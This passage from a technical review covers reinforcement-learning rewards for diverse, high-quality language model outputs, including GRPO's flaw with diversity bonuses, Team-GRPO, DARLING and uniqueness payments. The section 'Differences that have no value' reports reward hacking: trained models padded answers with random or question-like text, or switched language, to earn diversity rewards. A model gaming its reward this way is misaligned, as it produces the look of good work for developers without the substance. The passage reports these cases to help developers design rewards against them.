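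$$r_k - \bar r = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} r_j\right)$$

With an ordinary reward, the groupmates' rewards don't depend on proposal $k$, so subtracting them from its reward only reduces noise. A diversity bonus makes them depend on proposal $k$, so the subtraction also penalizes the proposal for whatever it adds to them. A proposal can even gain by lowering its groupmates' rewards, much as a worker in a rank-order tournament can win by hindering a colleague.

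We can work out how much of the bonus is left. The distance between two proposals raises both of their bonuses equally. A proposal's effect on its own bonus is therefore as large as its total effect on the others' bonuses. Call each of these effects 1. The correct weight is then $1 + 1 = 2$, while GRPO gives $1 - 1/(K-1)$. The share that remains is

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

This is 0 in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, and it stays below 1/2 for groups of any size.

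The problem is clearest in groups of two. Suppose two proposals both have quality 0.8, and the reward is quality times $(1 + 2d)$, where $d$ is 1 if their ideas differ and 0 otherwise. Each proposal receives 2.4 if the ideas differ and 0.8 if they are the same. GRPO gives both proposals an advantage of zero in either case, because their rewards are equal.

A larger bonus makes this worse. If two proposals have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 when the ideas are the same, but +0.3 and −0.3 when they differ. The bonus therefore makes GRPO discourage the slightly weaker proposal more strongly when it offers a different idea.

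### Credit for what a proposal adds

Gao and colleagues correct this with a method called Team-GRPO. To raise the total reward of the group, training can give every proposal credit for that total, $R(\mathcal{G})$. This is correct on average but very noisy, since a proposal gets credit for everything its groupmates did. Subtracting any number that does not depend on the proposal reduces the noise without changing the average update. A natural choice is the total reward the others would earn if the proposal were not there, scaled up to a group of $K$:

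$$A_k = R(\mathcal{G}) - \frac{K}{K-1}\,R(\mathcal{G} \setminus \{y_k\})$$

This equals $K$ times the change in the group's average reward when proposal $k$ joins, so it measures the proposal's marginal contribution.

For example, a group might have two proposals that use method A and score 6 each, and one that uses method B and scores 5. Each proposal also gets a bonus equal to 2 times the share of the other two proposals that use a different method from its own.

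| Proposal | Score | Bonus | Reward | GRPO advantage | Team-GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Method A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Method B | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | +3 |

Without the method B proposal, the other two would earn 6 each. Adding it raises the average from 6 to 7, which gives it a credit of 3. Without one of the method A proposals, the remaining two would earn 8 and 7. Adding it lowers the average from 7.5 to 7, which gives it a credit of −1.5.

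A developer can sometimes get the same result from GRPO by increasing the bonus. The bonus must be three times as large in groups of four and 7/3 times as large in groups of eight. No increase works in groups of two, where the bonus has no weight. Increasing the bonus also doesn't fully work if the reward multiplies quality by distance, because two proposals of different quality then receive unequal bonuses for the same distance.

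Team-GRPO needs no extra judging if the developer has already measured every score and pairwise distance. If a judge scores the whole set at once, it has to score the set again with each proposal removed in turn, which adds $K$ judgements per group. In groups of two, removing one proposal leaves nothing to compare the other with, so Gao and colleagues subtract an estimate based on the other proposal and the rest of the batch.

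The formula also shows that Team-GRPO would not work with rewards that depend only on rank. In *ArenaRL*, the average reward of every group is 0.5, whatever the proposals. Adding a proposal never changes that average, so its marginal contribution would always be zero. To combine Team-GRPO with comparisons, a developer would need to score proposals against a fixed outside reference, for example by the share of old proposals that each new one beats.

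Gao and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. It chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from its groupmates. After 500 steps of training, it chose each option this often:

| Training | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0.2 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
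| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 53.8% | 28.7% | 13.5% | 4.0% |

These shares are very close to what the theory predicts. Team-GRPO also gave the worthless option a 4% share, because the bonus rewards difference regardless of quality. The method optimizes the developer's reward more closely, so a badly chosen bonus also has more effect.

### Survey answers and open-ended requests

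GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the answers people gave in many countries. Gao and colleagues asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult of a given country, and rewarded it for matching how often people there chose each answer. They measured error as the squared difference between the model's frequencies and the survey's, summed over the answers. If people split 60 to 40 and the model always gives the majority answer, the error is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$.

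On questions held out of training, the model's error was 0.20 before training. With two sampled answers per question, GRPO raised the error to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. The reward included a penalty for matching another answer in the group. In a group of two, both answers receive the same penalty, so GRPO cancels it and reinforces whichever answer is more popular. With four or eight samples, GRPO's error was still 0.18, more than twice Team-GRPO's.

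The task in NoveltyBench is closer to writing proposals, because the model gives ten answers to each open-ended request. The benchmark's utility score adds up the quality of the answers that don't repeat an earlier one, with less weight on later answers. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
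| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten attempts. The model trained with Team-GRPO gave six different primes. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also found the Team-GRPO answers more varied and more useful as a set. But GRPO gave the better first answer, so it is the better choice for a developer whose users see only one answer.

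Neither experiment tested research proposals. The survey had a known target, the answers people gave, but research has no correct share of proposals for each method. NoveltyBench includes requests such as naming a horse, where many answers are equally good and none can fail a laboratory test as a research proposal can. The mathematics also applies to proposals, but the size of the benefit depends on how well a developer can measure their quality and how much they differ.

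### Multiplying quality by difference

Before Team-GRPO, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DARLING. It uses a trained classifier to check whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. Each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by its diversity, which is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 2/3 of its quality score. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others, so they keep their full scores.

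Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in groups of eight. They measured its quality by its win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test that GPT-4o judged.

| Reward | Win rate | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality, ordinary GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
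| Quality times diversity (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING beat ordinary GRPO on both measures. Omitting the division by the standard deviation could account for more than half of its lead in win rate, since that change alone raised the rate by 3.8 of the 6.4 points. The omission added little variety by itself but a great deal when combined with a diversity reward. When Li and colleagues put the division back into DARLING, the number of distinct answers fell to 3.35.

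DARLING also subtracts the group average, so these results seem to conflict with the finding that GRPO weakens diversity rewards. Group size probably explains much of the apparent conflict. In exact calculations for a reward like DARLING's, Gao and colleagues found that GRPO achieved 93% of Team-GRPO's total reward in groups of eight, 88% in groups of four and none of it in groups of two. A developer who can generate only two long proposals per prompt therefore shouldn't expect DARLING's results.

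### Paying only for unique answers

Another rule is to reward an idea only if nobody else submits it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies what happens when competitors all use the same AI tool. Suppose two people each submit one of two ideas, worth 3 and 2. They can't coordinate, so each picks the first idea with the same probability. The same is true of two samples from one generator.

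| Payment | Each picks the idea worth 3 | Average value of the ideas submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Full value, even for duplicates | 100% of the time | 3.0 |
| Duplicates split the value | 80% | 3.6 |
| Duplicates earn nothing | 60% | 3.8 |

The last column counts a duplicated idea once. Splitting the value encourages variety, but not enough. A person who duplicates the better idea still earns 1.5, even though the sponsor gains nothing from the duplicate. Paying nothing for duplicates fixes this, because each person's payment then equals the value their idea adds. Raghavan proves that this rule leads to the best possible result in the model for any number of competitors and ideas, provided that all competitors use the same probabilities.

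This reward can still fail in training. If two samples contain different ideas, they receive rewards of 3 and 2, and GRPO gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If they contain the same idea, both rewards are zero, and so are both advantages. GRPO therefore pushes the generator towards always writing the idea worth 3, even though both samples then receive nothing. When Gao and colleagues calculated the outcome for a reward of this kind, GRPO reached only 3% of the best total in groups of two.

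A payment for uniqueness is already a marginal contribution, so a developer could use it directly as the reward, after subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the group, such as the average reward on other prompts. Applying Team-GRPO as well would count each proposal's effect on its groupmates twice.

Raghavan tested the model with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. The usual rules give a point only for a unique valid answer. The main experiments instead split the point among players who gave the same answer, because rewarding only unique answers would remove the gap between what players choose and what is best for the group. Six small language models played 25 rounds, and each player could adjust the randomness of its model's answers. With more competitors, players chose more randomness, though still less than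 was best for the group.

Competition also changed which model was best. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when it played alone, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5, but Phi scored higher with enough competitors. Llama's answers became more varied at higher randomness, but many of the additional answers were wrong, while Phi could produce many different valid ones. A developer comparing proposal generators should therefore count how many different good proposals each one can write. Testing one proposal per question could pick the wrong generator, and so could a measure of variety that includes bad proposals.

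### Paying for the lead over the runner-up

Training for the best of several samples also rewards marginal contribution, since the top proposal raises the best score by its lead over the runner-up. The winner earns this same lead in the auction that Letina and Schmutzler describe. The bonus tournament is a coarser version that pays nothing for a small lead and a fixed amount for a large one. This comparison is an inference from two sets of formulas, one for suppliers choosing approaches and one for samples from a single generator.

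If it holds, a developer has less reason than a buyer to use the bonus. A buyer prefers the bonus tournament because the auction pays suppliers more, but that doesn't matter when the reward is only a number. The auction also adjusts automatically, whereas the bonus must match the lead that the best pair of approaches can produce, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

A threshold helps when the judge is unreliable. If the judge's error on each proposal has a standard deviation of 1 point, two equally good proposals will appear 1.1 points apart on average, and at least 4 points apart less than 1% of the time. But once a generator writes proposals of similar quality, a 4-point lead becomes so rare that most groups provide no training signal.

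In groups of two proposals, rewarding the winner for its lead under GRPO still trains the generator for the average score. Suppose the proposals score 9 and 6, so the winner's reward is 3 and the loser's is 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward of 1.5, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −1.5, the same as for the original scores. Some max@k methods, such as PKPO, avoid this problem, and Gao and colleagues show that these methods are special cases of the Team-GRPO formula.

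In the supplier example, a single generator also can't assign one sample to 0.25 and the other to 0.75, only choose between them at random. With two samples, it picks the same approach for both half the time, and the better result averages 8.25. With eight samples, it nearly always tries both approaches, and the best result averages almost 9. A generator that always chooses 0.5 has a best result of 8 with any number of samples, although its proposals are better on average (8 against 7.5).

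This advantage depends on not knowing the ideal point. If a developer always uses one judge with a fixed taste, the generator can learn what that judge favors and repeat it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on a range of possible reward functions, so that giving varied answers becomes the rational response to uncertainty. A developer could randomly draw a judge or a weighting of the criteria for each group of proposals, then reward the proposal that scores best by that standard. The judges would need to disagree about things that matter, since random changes in taste would only add noise.

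### Differences that have no value

A reward for difference also gives a generator something new to exploit. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses look diverse. When the researchers rewarded diversity only to the extent that a response resembled the question, the model added text superficially related to the question. This padding did not appear when a reward model judged the whole response instead of only the final answer.

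Rewards based on wording are especially easy to exploit. Li and colleagues tried a version of DARLING that rewarded four-word sequences found in no other response in the group. On mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty. It solved 22.5% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 23.4% with ordinary GRPO and 26.9% with standard DARLING. On open-ended requests, it gave 3.59 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 5.49 with standard DARLING.

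*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* also used word overlap to penalise ideas that resembled those of the previous round. Similarity stayed steady during training, which the researchers took as a sign of continued exploration. However, word overlap can stay steady even if the generator is describing the same few methods in new terms.

For research ideas, variety is probably better measured in the methods proposed than in the wording. *REI* (2026) trained models to propose ideas and measured variety in the choice of individual tokens, in the wording and in the methods. Different ways of training reduced token variety by similar amounts and wording variety only slightly. They differed mainly in how they affected the variety of methods. Only one, SPOD, led to more varied methods than the starting model on all three measures of method variety.

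How a reward combines distances also matters. If eight proposals use two methods, four each, every proposal differs from four of the other seven and earns 57% of the maximum for average distance. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead uses the distance to the closest proposal in the group, so all eight would earn zero. This favours a set with no near-duplicates, but a single copy removes a good proposal's whole diversity reward.

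The same system rewards diversity only if a response reaches a quality threshold that depends on the prompt. Multiplying quality by distance protects less well against poor proposals that are merely different. A poor proposal with quality 3 and distance 1 scores 3.0, while a good one with quality 8 and distance 0.3 scores only 2.4. With a threshold of 6, the poor proposal would get no diversity reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) is stricter on reasoning problems. It rewards only correct answers, caps the diversity reward and reduces its weight as training continues.

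Proposals have no answer key, so a judge would have to decide which ones pass the threshold. If that judge marks down unfamiliar methods, the most different proposals are the least likely to pass. Setting a low threshold, where the judge checks only for specific defects, would reduce this problem.

The measure of difference should also reflect why a sponsor wants variety, since proposals that look different can still fail for the same reason. A developer could ask a judge whether a single disappointing result would make both proposals in a pair fail, instead of asking a classifier whether they mean the same thing. Experts could check some of the judge's answers before training, because a generator can also learn to make proposals look independent when they aren't.
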